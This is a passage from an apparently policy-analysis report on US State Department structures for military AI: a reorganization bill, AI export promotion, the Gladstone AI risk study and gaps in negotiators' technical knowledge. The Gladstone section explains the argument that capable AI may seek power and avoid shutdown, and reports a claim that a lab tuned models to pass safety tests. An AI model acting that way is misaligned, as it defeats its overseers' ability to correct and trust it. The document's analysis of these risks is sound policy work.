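Self introduced H.R. 5247 on September 10, 2025, to write the new structure into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled it for a meeting a week later. The bill had not become law by late March 2026, when DiNanno and Self were still using an official title that it would have replaced, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

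The House bill *H. R. 5247* (2025) would rename DiNanno's post Under Secretary for International Security Affairs, dropping arms control from the title but keeping it among the duties. It would require the secretary of state to maintain both ACN and ET. Existing legal references to the older verification and arms-control posts would apply to the head of ACN, which would preserve the compliance duties that Congress created in 1999.

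The bill gives ACN less attention than the other four main bureaus in the T family. It contains a separate funding clause for each of those four, though none specifies an amount, while ACN would depend on the under secretary's general funds. The bill also lists duties for the head of ET, including advising the secretary on lethal autonomous systems and AI, but leaves most of ACN's work for the under secretary to define.

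Without such a law, a future secretary of state would be largely free to rearrange the bureaus again. They could return military AI to an arms-control bureau to revive the declaration, or close ET if they disliked the subject.

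## Does promoting American AI abroad work against restraint?

Export promotion probably makes limits on military AI a lower priority at the State Department, but there is no documented case of officials dropping such a limit to win an AI sale. No foreign government appears to have accepted a limit in exchange for American AI, either. The officials who promote AI exports can offer chips, loans and trade privileges, while those who handle norms for military AI have much less to offer. The arms-control bureaus also do commercial work and have helped loosen export rules for drones.

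### From a proposal to a loan

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 through *Executive Order 14320* (2025). The order's stated aims include getting other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and "governance models", and making them less dependent on AI from adversaries.

The process starts with a consortium of companies that together offer all five layers of an AI system: hardware such as chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses. The order's examples of applications were all civilian, such as healthcare and agriculture. Commerce added "defense" to the examples in April 2026, when it invited proposals in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

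An American company must lead each consortium, and American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. No member may be based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

Commerce first checks that a proposal is complete and then aims to decide within 60 days. It consults State, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office, but the secretary of commerce makes the choice. Commerce uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of winners. Officials consider whether a proposal follows the rules, advances the order's goals and has good cybersecurity. They also consider national security, including who would use the technology and for what.

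None of these criteria covers how a buyer's military would test or supervise the AI. State could ask about this as part of end use, but often too early to get a useful answer. These consortia are standing teams that don't have to name a buyer when they apply, so State may review a package before anyone knows which military might use it.

The Commerce Department places each selected package on a "menu" that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. The sellers still have to find customers and get export licenses, although the government may review their license applications sooner.

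State has a larger role in financing. The secretary of state chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates the agencies that can help pay for a deal. President Biden established the group in June 2024, building on a 2019 law about commercial diplomacy, so State had this job before the Trump administration applied it to AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the strategy the White House issued with the order, also calls for the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency to help arrange deals.

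A ministry that wanted an American data center might get a loan guarantee for the chips, insurance for an American investor against political upheaval, and a study of whether the local grid could support the center. State would try to get the agencies to back the deal, but it could not order any of them to lend, because each applies its own legal and financial rules.

The order also puts the secretary of state in charge of a government-wide strategy for promoting American AI exports. The secretary must support "pro innovation" rules in partner countries and analyze foreign regulations that could make American products less competitive. The order does not mention the under secretary for arms control.

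### What Commerce had approved by December 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 successful consortia on November 16, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term.

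One of the 33 consortia is Salesforce's, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its package combines the company's cloud system, data software and AI agents, which can run on Salesforce's own models or other companies'. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

Commerce approved packages rather than countries, so there is no official list of approved buyers. No sale or loan under the program seems to have been made public by early December. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies seek help with a single foreign deal without offering all five layers.

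The largest recent commitment to one country came outside this process. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centers in Qatar run by American companies. The agreement has rules on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and Commerce will monitor compliance. The announcement contains nothing about military use.

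### Pax Silica

The State Department's main initiative on AI trade is Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and other goods that AI requires. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, runs it. Helberg, who is outside the T family, also oversees CDP, which handles most of the department's AI policy.

Helberg called the coalition "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" at its second summit in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity there and argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that by the end of the summit the coalition had 24 members and 35 countries had endorsed the declaration. Argentina,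 Germany and the Netherlands were among the new signatories.

*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance at the summit. Helberg announced a workforce program with Stanford University. He also announced Pax Pass, a system for moving valuable AI supplies more quickly after verifying the cargo. Pax Pass would begin in Panama.

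In November the United States and nine partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports. It is unclear how the partners will pay for their plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund, or who will monitor them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

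For both Pax Silica and the Political Declaration, State gathered signatures on a short text and then set up working groups. But Pax Silica's members can hope for investment and easier trade, and the department has kept that coalition going, whereas it let the Political Declaration's meetings lapse after one plenary. The department can evidently still organize governments around AI when its leaders want to.

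The benefits may also come with pressure to take sides. By August the department had prepared a letter to tell the 35 endorsers of the June text that they had to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

### Commercial work in the T family

The arms-control bureaus also promote American industry. When DiNanno described ACN's achievements to the Senate in March 2026, he began with nuclear energy. One civilian nuclear cooperation agreement had entered into force since the merger, and the bureau had finished negotiating five more. DiNanno said the resulting deals would be "lucrative for U.S. nuclear industries and American workers".

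American companies generally need such an agreement with the buyer's government before they can export a reactor or its fuel. A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections and promise not to use what it buys for explosives. It also needs American consent to reprocess the fuel. The Atomic Energy Act sets these conditions, so a negotiator can't simply drop them to help a sale. In this trade, selling and preventing the spread of weapons can be parts of the same job, although the limits bind the buyer much more than the United States.

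Drone exports are harder to reconcile with restraint. ACN and Political-Military Affairs changed the licensing rules so that American companies could compete more easily abroad, and DiNanno said the changes would also make it harder for adversaries to evade controls. The department now treats a request for an advanced drone much like one for a crewed fighter aircraft.

The older policy grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting missiles and drones that could carry large payloads over long distances. The United States and the other members restrained their own sales. An arms-control bureau relaxed this limit partly to benefit American sellers, although there is a reasonable argument that rules written for missiles fit reusable aircraft badly and that buyers were turning to China.

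Political-Military Affairs has eased other rules too. Foreign governments must buy some military items through the US government rather than directly from a company, and the bureau cut the list of those items from more than 125 to 87.

ET's commercial role is less direct. The bureau promotes an American "gold standard" for AI security, and American products will probably already meet it when other governments adopt it. DiNanno did not describe this as sales work, and better security is useful whoever supplies it. But AI security mostly means protecting models, data and chips from theft and tampering, so a military could protect its targeting software very well and still let it choose targets without human review.

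### A sale with a condition attached

Suppose a foreign government wants to buy an American AI package for its defense ministry. The package includes advanced chips, a data center, an American AI model, and an application that identifies vehicles in drone video. An official in ET wants the buyer to promise that a person will approve every strike that relies on the software. The buyer replies that a Chinese supplier has not asked for that promise.

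This example is hypothetical, but the offices and most of their powers are real.

| Office | What it could offer | What it could withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | A place on the menu and faster license review | Licenses for the chips |
| State's economic under secretary | Closer cooperation through Pax Silica | Diplomatic support for the deal |
| Agencies in the Economic Diplomacy Action Group | Loans, guarantees, insurance and studies | The same financing |
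| Political-Military Affairs | A license for specially designed military software | That license |
| ACN and ET | Advice on testing and training, and support for the buyer's reputation | Very little directly, though they can object within State |

Commerce would lead on the package as a whole, and Helberg's staff and the American embassy would probably support the sale. ET's official would be asking for something no other office needed to finish the deal.

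The official's best ally might be the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs. Software designed specifically for military use can need a State Department license, which the bureau issues and can attach conditions to. DiNanno, who oversees the bureau, could therefore require the promise before licensing the targeting software, without Commerce's agreement, although the Pentagon would normally have a say. He would have less control over the chips and the general-purpose model, which the buyer could combine with targeting software from elsewhere.

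Helberg and DiNanno have the same rank, so a disagreement between them would go to the secretary or a deputy. The secretary also chairs the financing group and is responsible for the export strategy. The secretary could make financing depend on the promise, but could also easily overrule ET to get the sale.

State, the Pentagon and the Energy Department can object to a chip license application under an order that President Clinton signed in 1995. An unresolved case goes from a committee chaired by Commerce to assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. ISN used to handle much of this review for State, so ACN probably does now. That would let the arms controllers slow a sale, but their objections would have to survive several appeals.

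The White House can also take over. In November 2026 Commerce issued new restrictions on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, so Commerce may have disagreed with this one. The rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), allows Commerce to add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. As written, it therefore lets Commerce add countries without the State Department's advice.

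In the hypothetical sale, a likely compromise would be to complete the deal and separately invite the buyer to endorse the Political Declaration. The declaration does not require a person to approve each strike, so ET's official would have lost on the main issue.

### Does selling AI make limits costlier?

One argument against export promotion is that it changes what officials get credit for. Commerce measures success by the dollar value of deals, and no one publishes a comparable total for accidents that better testing prevented. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports that government advocacy won more than $383 billion in deals between January 2025 and October 2026, over five times the total for the same period under President Biden. The figure covers all kinds of exports and depends on how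 much credit the government takes for each deal.

Limits would also be most likely to lose sales in the markets Commerce most wants. The call for proposals favors markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. That buyer can threaten to go elsewhere if Washington asks for too much. State's duty to look for foreign regulations that hurt American products could add to the problem, since a buyer's own strict rules on military AI might be among them. The order does not exempt such rules, although it was probably written with civilian ones in mind.

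The Political Declaration's measures would rarely threaten a sale, because a seller can provide training, test results and records fairly cheaply. Requiring human approval of every strike would make a sale harder, but the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a more direct obstacle to such a rule than the exports program is.

The timing does not show that exports caused the department to turn against talks on military AI. The United States voted against the UN's military AI resolution five months before Commerce invited proposals, and its explanation of the vote cited no sale that the resolution endangered. A preference for American dominance in AI may explain both policies.

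House records released in November 2026 come closer to showing that commerce outweighed security. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. The licenses are evidence that officials will sometimes accept a risk from their main rival for the sake of sales or some other bargain. But denying chips to China is mainly a way to keep an American advantage, so approving the sales did not remove a limit on American military AI.

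The new drone rules are a better example of the harm critics fear. They show arms-control officials weighing industry's position in the world market alongside the case for restricting exports. No comparable decision about a military AI package is publicly known, perhaps because the program had only just approved its first packages.

### Could sales carry limits with them?

Export promotion could support restraint if American products came with American standards. Companies in the program must describe how they will secure their systems and which cybersecurity standards they will follow. If a foreign military bought a well-documented model and learned to test it, the sale might improve safety more than another country signing the declaration would. American suppliers would also stay in contact with users and could report faults and deliver updates.

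The government has shown that it can hold back sales of advanced American AI over security concerns, at least temporarily. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted the limits in June 2026 after reviewing national security concerns. But the restrictions do not appear to have set any rules for how foreign armies could use the models, and the decision belonged to Commerce.

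The conditions that buyers do accept have a similar purpose. The rules in the Qatar agreement help keep American chips from unauthorized users. The November chip rule requires new licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Many American companies are exempt. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter controls. This is strong leverage, but Washington is using it to keep computing power from companies based in China and other countries of concern.

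Endorsing the Political Declaration does not seem to earn a government better treatment. Singapore endorsed it in 2023 and still faces the new license requirement. Qatar was not on the official list of endorsers in November 2023, and nothing in Commerce's announcement of the chip agreement suggests that anyone asked Qatar to join.

The United States could use its support for AI exports to seek limits on military use. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Washington supports such a deal without asking for anything, it gives up leverage. By the same reasoning, officials would have to ask for limits on military use before approving licenses or financing, while the buyer still needed something from them.

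The United States would keep some leverage after a sale. The Qatar agreement runs through 2028, so the Commerce Department can slow later shipments. Up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips would be in data centers operated by American companies, which could suspend a customer's access. A buyer that owned its chips and ran a downloadable model on them would be much harder to influence.

The conditions in the nuclear agreements work largely because Congress made them compulsory and international inspectors can check nuclear material. A serious effort on AI would probably need similar legal force and inspection, but no law requires an AI buyer to limit military use, and software is harder to inspect than uranium. Conditions on AI sales would also bind only the buyer unless American forces accepted them too. Limits on buyers alone could still prevent accidents, but they would be closer to nonproliferation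 than to mutual restraint.

The second phase of the exports program is a better opportunity to try this. Its applications concern specific deals, so State can know who the buyer is and whether its military will use the technology. Officials in ACN or ET can propose a condition on military use for an actual contract.

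## What came of the AI risk studies the department commissioned?

Neither of the State Department's two main studies of AI risk seems to have changed American policy. ISN paid a small company, Gladstone AI, for a report that proposed outlawing the training of the most powerful models. The International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the secretary of state, wrote a more conventional report at the request of Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins. Other government agencies have since taken some steps that resemble Gladstone's advice, but there is no sign that the report influenced them.

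### A contract signed before ChatGPT

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The brothers had run an AI company backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley program for start-ups. According to VentureBeat, the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 convinced them that larger models would soon be far more capable, and they left their company to study the risks.

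They began briefing American officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team's job, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found officials who were receptive in ISN, which already dealt with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. TIME names the bureau but not the office within it. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, and public records show that the report was commissioned in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

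So ISN acted before public alarm about AI gave it a political reason to. But Gladstone had raised the question with the bureau, which then hired Gladstone to answer it. The contract was also small by the T family's standards. The adviser on chemical and biological weapons who described losing their job in the 2025 layoffs had managed programs worth about two hundred times as much.

beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes Gladstone's description of the job: to assess "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proliferation was ISN's normal concern, but misalignment could be dangerous even if no other country or terrorist group ever obtained the technology.

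### Two dangers and a race

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024) divides the catastrophic risks into weaponization and loss of control. In weaponization, people use AI to carry out cyberattacks, design biological or chemical weapons, or direct swarms of armed robots. In loss of control, an AI system becomes too capable for humans to contain. The report associates this danger mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant field.

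According to the argument about loss of control, a very capable AI system could resist its operators whatever its goal, even if nobody built it to be hostile. Developers train a system to achieve goals, but they lack a reliable way to make sure those goals are the ones they intended. A very capable system will find effective strategies, and for most goals these include gaining power and avoiding shutdown, because a system that is off can't achieve anything.

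Competition among AI companies makes both risks worse. The first company to build AGI may collect most of the profits, so each has a strong reason to add capabilities quickly and little financial reason to pay for safety. Poor security could let a foreign government steal a model and use it as a weapon. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, creates a similar risk, because users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards and the company can't take the weights back.

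In *On the Gladstone Report*, a long and mostly sympathetic review, Mowshowitz (2024) thought this account left out a danger. Even if AI systems did what their developers intended, companies and governments might hand them more and more decisions to keep up with competitors. Better alignment research would not stop that, although international limits might slow it.

### Five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort.

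| Line of effort | Who would act | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | Executive branch, within one to three years | An observatory to monitor AI, a task force, required safeguards for developers, controls on chips and other supplies |
| Preparedness | Executive branch | Training for officials, a list of warning signs, contingency plans |
| Research | Government funders and standards bodies | Money for safety research, security and safety standards |
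| Permanent regulation | Congress, for the period after four years | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers |
| International rules | The United States and other governments | Safeguards in international law, an agency to verify them, a supply-chain regime with allies |

The new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would decide who could train and deploy advanced models. Its emergency powers could include a general moratorium, according to Mowshowitz, though companies could sue for their losses if the government had acted without good reason.

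Only the last line of effort fell mainly to the State Department. American embassies would raise the risks with foreign leaders, and the US ambassador to the UN would propose an intergovernmental commission on advanced AI. The long-term aim was a treaty that applied the domestic limits everywhere, with an International AI Agency to check compliance. Because American companies led the field, such a treaty would have been a real restraint, much stricter than anything in the Political Declaration.

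The supply-chain regime is closer to an attempt to gain advantage. The United States and its allies would control who could buy advanced chips, and countries outside the group would have to accept the result. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign a treaty on those terms, and found no explanation of how the plan would work if China refused. Rusk's 1963 proposal on nuclear technology had the same weakness, since countries without the technology would have had to trust those that already had it.

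### Where the example limits stood

Harris and colleagues based their limits on "breakout" time, a term from nuclear nonproliferation for how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they used it to mean how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. In their example, they aimed for a breakout time of at least 18 months for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

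A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. About 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do that much arithmetic in 18 months. One reader of the review calculated that Meta, with 350,000 of these chips, could use about 10²⁷ FLOP to train a single model within a year.

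The report illustrated its licensing system with four tiers. The top three, as Mowshowitz describes them, were:

| Tier | Training compute | Treatment in the example | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers check the model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a score of 70 percent moves it up a tier | Not given |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Strict controls, because a leak of the weights could do irreversible harm to national security | GPT-3.5 |
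| 4 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2 |

By these numbers, GPT-4 was already at about twice the limit when the report came out, but TIME described the example ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The accounts may differ because it is uncertain how much computing power those models used. Either way, the example ban would have stopped the next generation of models.

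Developers have since trained models with far more compute than Gladstone's example would have allowed. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed federal rules that would cover a handful of companies (ARI 2026). The rules would apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit in Gladstone's example.

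Other rules have used similar compute thresholds without making training illegal. The European Union's AI Act subjects models to extra scrutiny from 10²⁵ FLOP, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Edouard Harris replied to the review that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they showed how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that any fixed number might soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought readers would always treat such numbers as proposals. The reply did not change the main recommendation, which was that Congress outlaw training above a limit set by the regulator.

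Any limit on computing power also weakens with time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The report acknowledged this and suggested that the regulator explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. It conceded that this could hurt American companies and might prove unworkable. Another reader of the review pointed out that a legal cap would make matters worse by giving researchers a stronger reason to find such improvements.

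### What two hundred interviews can support

The authors spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and safety organizations, and formal and informal contacts at the leading laboratories. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris says the team sought out people skeptical of AI risk as well as worried researchers. The team also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations.

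That is wide access for a company of four people, but the report's most striking evidence comes from a few unnamed people at unnamed laboratories. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes one person who said their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their employer expected to build AGI soon but could not contain it. A third, with direct knowledge of one laboratory, thought it was tuning its models to pass safety tests.

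Jeremie Harris said many of these people feared that speaking publicly would cost them their influence at work. That is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity prevents the companies from answering specific accusations and outsiders from checking them. He also told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their lab was unprepared. Without that figure, a skeptic could assume the quotations came from the three most worried people out of 200.

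The report's risk estimates are weaker still. Experts at leading laboratories put the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4 and 20 percent. According to Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, the report warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. Edouard Harris later said that only five to ten people had answered, according to Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. The question was also vague, since a close election can have global and irreversible effects. No such catastrophe occurred in 2024, but that barely tests the estimates, because even the highest left an 80 percent chance that none would occur.

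On loss of control, the authors admitted that there was no direct evidence that a future AGI would be dangerous or that it would be safe. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and argued that the possible harm was so severe and permanent that policy needed a wide margin of safety. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be, which must be settled to justify a ban on training.

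The interviews support the recommendations on security better than those on compute limits. If technical staff think a determined spy could steal their company's models, the government has good reason to require better security, whatever it believes about AGI. But their testimony can't establish that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP is safer than training one with 10²⁶.

Under the plan, the regulator could end a ban by raising the limit once developers had shown that the most advanced models were safe. But the report warned regulators not to rely heavily on safety tests, because companies can manipulate them and a test can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. If so, it is hard to see what evidence would justify raising the limit.

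### Objections to the plan

Gregory Allen, who ran the AI center at the Washington think tank CSIS, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock. He was more sympathetic to worries about open models, but said developers might publish them from Europe instead. Edouard Harris said the team had spent a long time looking for an alternative to restricting open models. He thought open models benefited safety research, but that their dangers would outweigh those benefits as models improved.

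Some critics rejected the report's premise. Krietzberg called its focus on AGI a "glaring hole", since AGI did not exist and many experts doubted it ever would. He also objected that the report ignored harm that AI was already causing. The first objection is weaker now that models are much more capable, and the existence of present harms doesn't reduce the security risks. David Bader, a data scientist Krietzberg interviewed, saw plenty of hype about AI but liked the plan, especially its proposals on supply chains and laboratory security. He doubted that international rules on this scale were achievable.

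Mowshowitz already believed most of the report's warning, which makes his criticism of its recommendations more useful. He supported licensing but thought 10²⁷ FLOP was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban. He also complained that the report did not answer what he considered the best argument against regulation, which is that governments usually regulate badly and the largest companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage.

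The authors had interests in the subject. Gladstone sells AI briefings to government employees, and the plan called for much more training for officials. Beall left the company around the time of publication to start a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety. These interests don't make the analysis wrong, and the brothers' advice would have hurt the industry where they had made their careers. But a bureau that wanted a neutral assessment might have asked a second contractor to check the first one's work.

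### The advisory board's seven subjects

The International Security Advisory Board finished its report in October 2023, and the department published it the following June. Edwards (2024), in *Secretary of State’s Advisory Board Considers Potential Impact of AI*, lists its seven subjects:

- nuclear weapons and proliferation
- biological and chemical threats
- autonomous weapons
- supply chains, exports and trade
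- responsible state behavior and human rights
- uses of AI in intelligence
- staff and expertise

Under these headings, the board mostly asked how AI would affect problems the T family already worked on and how officials could use it. For example, it suggested that State work with intelligence agencies to detect nuclear programs early using AI and large datasets. It also wanted the department to adopt new methods from the national laboratories for judging whether such a program could produce weapons. On biology, it recommended that State prepare with other governments for harmful uses of AI and promote security among American allies in gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. None of the headings is about losing control of AI itself.

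The board's boldest advice was that State should prepare a diplomatic strategy for launching a separate process to write a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven months earlier, a department spokesperson had said that trying to negotiate a binding instrument was likely to fail. The board also told State to maintain its position on the phrase "human control". Edwards doesn't explain that position, but American officials usually preferred "human judgment", so the board was probably telling them to keep doing so.

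Jenkins did not have to follow this advice. The United States was still resisting a binding treaty in November 2026, when governments met to decide what should follow the UN expert group's work. At least in public, the panel Jenkins had consulted was thus more willing to consider new limits than the diplomats who worked for her.

State also sought outside advice on a narrower subject, confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command and communications. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group, developed recommendations for the department, according to IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*. Presidents Biden and Xi later addressed part of that subject in their 2024 statement on human control, but no public evidence connects the statement to IST's work. The department does not appear to have announced another study of catastrophic AI risk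 since Gladstone's.

### What the government did instead

The Gladstone report says on its first page that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to Egan, adding that State constantly assesses how AI fits its goal of protecting American interests. Asked about the report, a White House spokesperson pointed to Biden's executive order and called for bipartisan legislation, but did not take up any of the recommendations. The department did not tell TIME whether ISN had decided to add AI to the risks it monitored.

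Policy on open models moved in the opposite direction. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government do more of its own research on these models, to support an open ecosystem while addressing the risks. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains that the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy went further and encouraged developers to publish them. The strategy called for fewer regulations, but AGORA's summary of it also lists research on how models work, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity. Gladstone had recommended some of these, as had many others by then.

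In 2026 the government began to intervene more directly. An executive order set up a classified process for identifying models with advanced cyber abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That June, the Commerce Department placed temporary restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

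ARI wrote that by August the administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models without saying what criteria it used. Three states had passed laws on frontier AI safety, and Congress was considering several bills. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a proposal for federal legislation.

This somewhat resembles Gladstone's first line of effort, in which the executive branch acts before Congress does. Allen's prediction that Washington would avoid hard limits without a shock now seems too confident, although the government has blocked releases rather than outlawed training. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced policy. New models gave officials more immediate reasons to act, and Commerce and the national security agencies led the work. Gladstone also wanted a licensing agency with a firm basis in law, whereas companies in 2026 faced decisions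 based on criteria they could not see.

### What does paying for a study show?

The contract shows that some officials in ISN took catastrophic AI risk seriously before most of Washington did. The bureau's mission could explain this, since a nonproliferation bureau might worry about a dangerous technology that others could steal or copy. An interest in influence could explain it equally well, because the bureau wanted to know whether to add AI to its responsibilities, and new responsibilities can bring staff and money.

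Commissioning the studies does not show that ISN wanted a ban on training or an international AI agency, because the bureau invited bids sixteen months before it received those recommendations. We can infer little either way from the disclaimer, because such notices are routine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, has a similar one, even though the EU had already written a compute threshold into law.

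The bureau's actions after it received the report would be better evidence. There is no public sign that ISN hired someone to develop the treaty proposal, circulated a draft position to other departments, or asked Congress for authority over AI. Officials may have tried privately to take such steps and failed, or the report may have educated some of the people who attended the workshops. ISN had little time to build on the report, because the department merged the bureau seventeen months after receiving it and gave responsibility for AI threats to ET.

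ISN also lacked the power to carry out most of the plan, which depended on Congress, the White House and Commerce. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary could use the 1995 JASON study at once, because she ran the department that built the weapons and the president was about to decide on the test ban. ISN had no comparable decision to influence, and it received the report eleven months before a new president took office.

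## Does the department know enough about AI to negotiate over it?

The State Department probably doesn't know enough on its own. It has trained hundreds of officers in cyber policy and can borrow nuclear scientists from the Energy Department, but there is little public evidence that ACN or ET employs many people who know how to test an AI system. State relies mostly on the Pentagon and private companies for expertise in military AI, and those are the organizations that a limit would restrict.

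### What a promise to test AI would require

Negotiators need to know what an AI system can do, how engineers test it, what another government could check, and which limits would change behavior. They would need all of this even for a modest commitment, such as a promise by two governments to test military AI before deploying it. The Political Declaration calls for testing but sets no minimum standard, so the negotiators would have to write one.

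Negotiators would first have to decide what a promise to test military AI covers. A software update can change how a system behaves, and a commander can give a general-purpose model a job that nobody tested it for. A negotiator who thought of AI as a finished product, like a missile, might accept a single test before a system enters service. A careful text would say which updates and new uses require another test.

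The test itself is just as easy to get wrong. A target-recognition program might identify 98 percent of tanks in clear photographs and far fewer in fog. Developers can also train a program on examples that closely resemble the test, which raises its score without making it more reliable. If the text required only a "pass", each government could choose conditions under which its own system did well.

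Checking the other side is harder still. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether anyone tested a drone's software. A government could hand over its test records, which it might have falsified, or let foreign inspectors run the tests, which could teach them how to defeat the system. An expert might suggest a compromise, such as letting inspectors watch the system handle new images without showing them its code. A negotiator who didn't know about such options might accept the records as proof or conclude that verification was impossible.

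The pass mark also determines whom the agreement restricts. Neither country has to change anything if both countries' systems already exceed it, but if only one country's systems do, only the other has to change. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An American negotiator would need technical help to notice the same tactic in a proposal about AI.

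### How many experts does State have?

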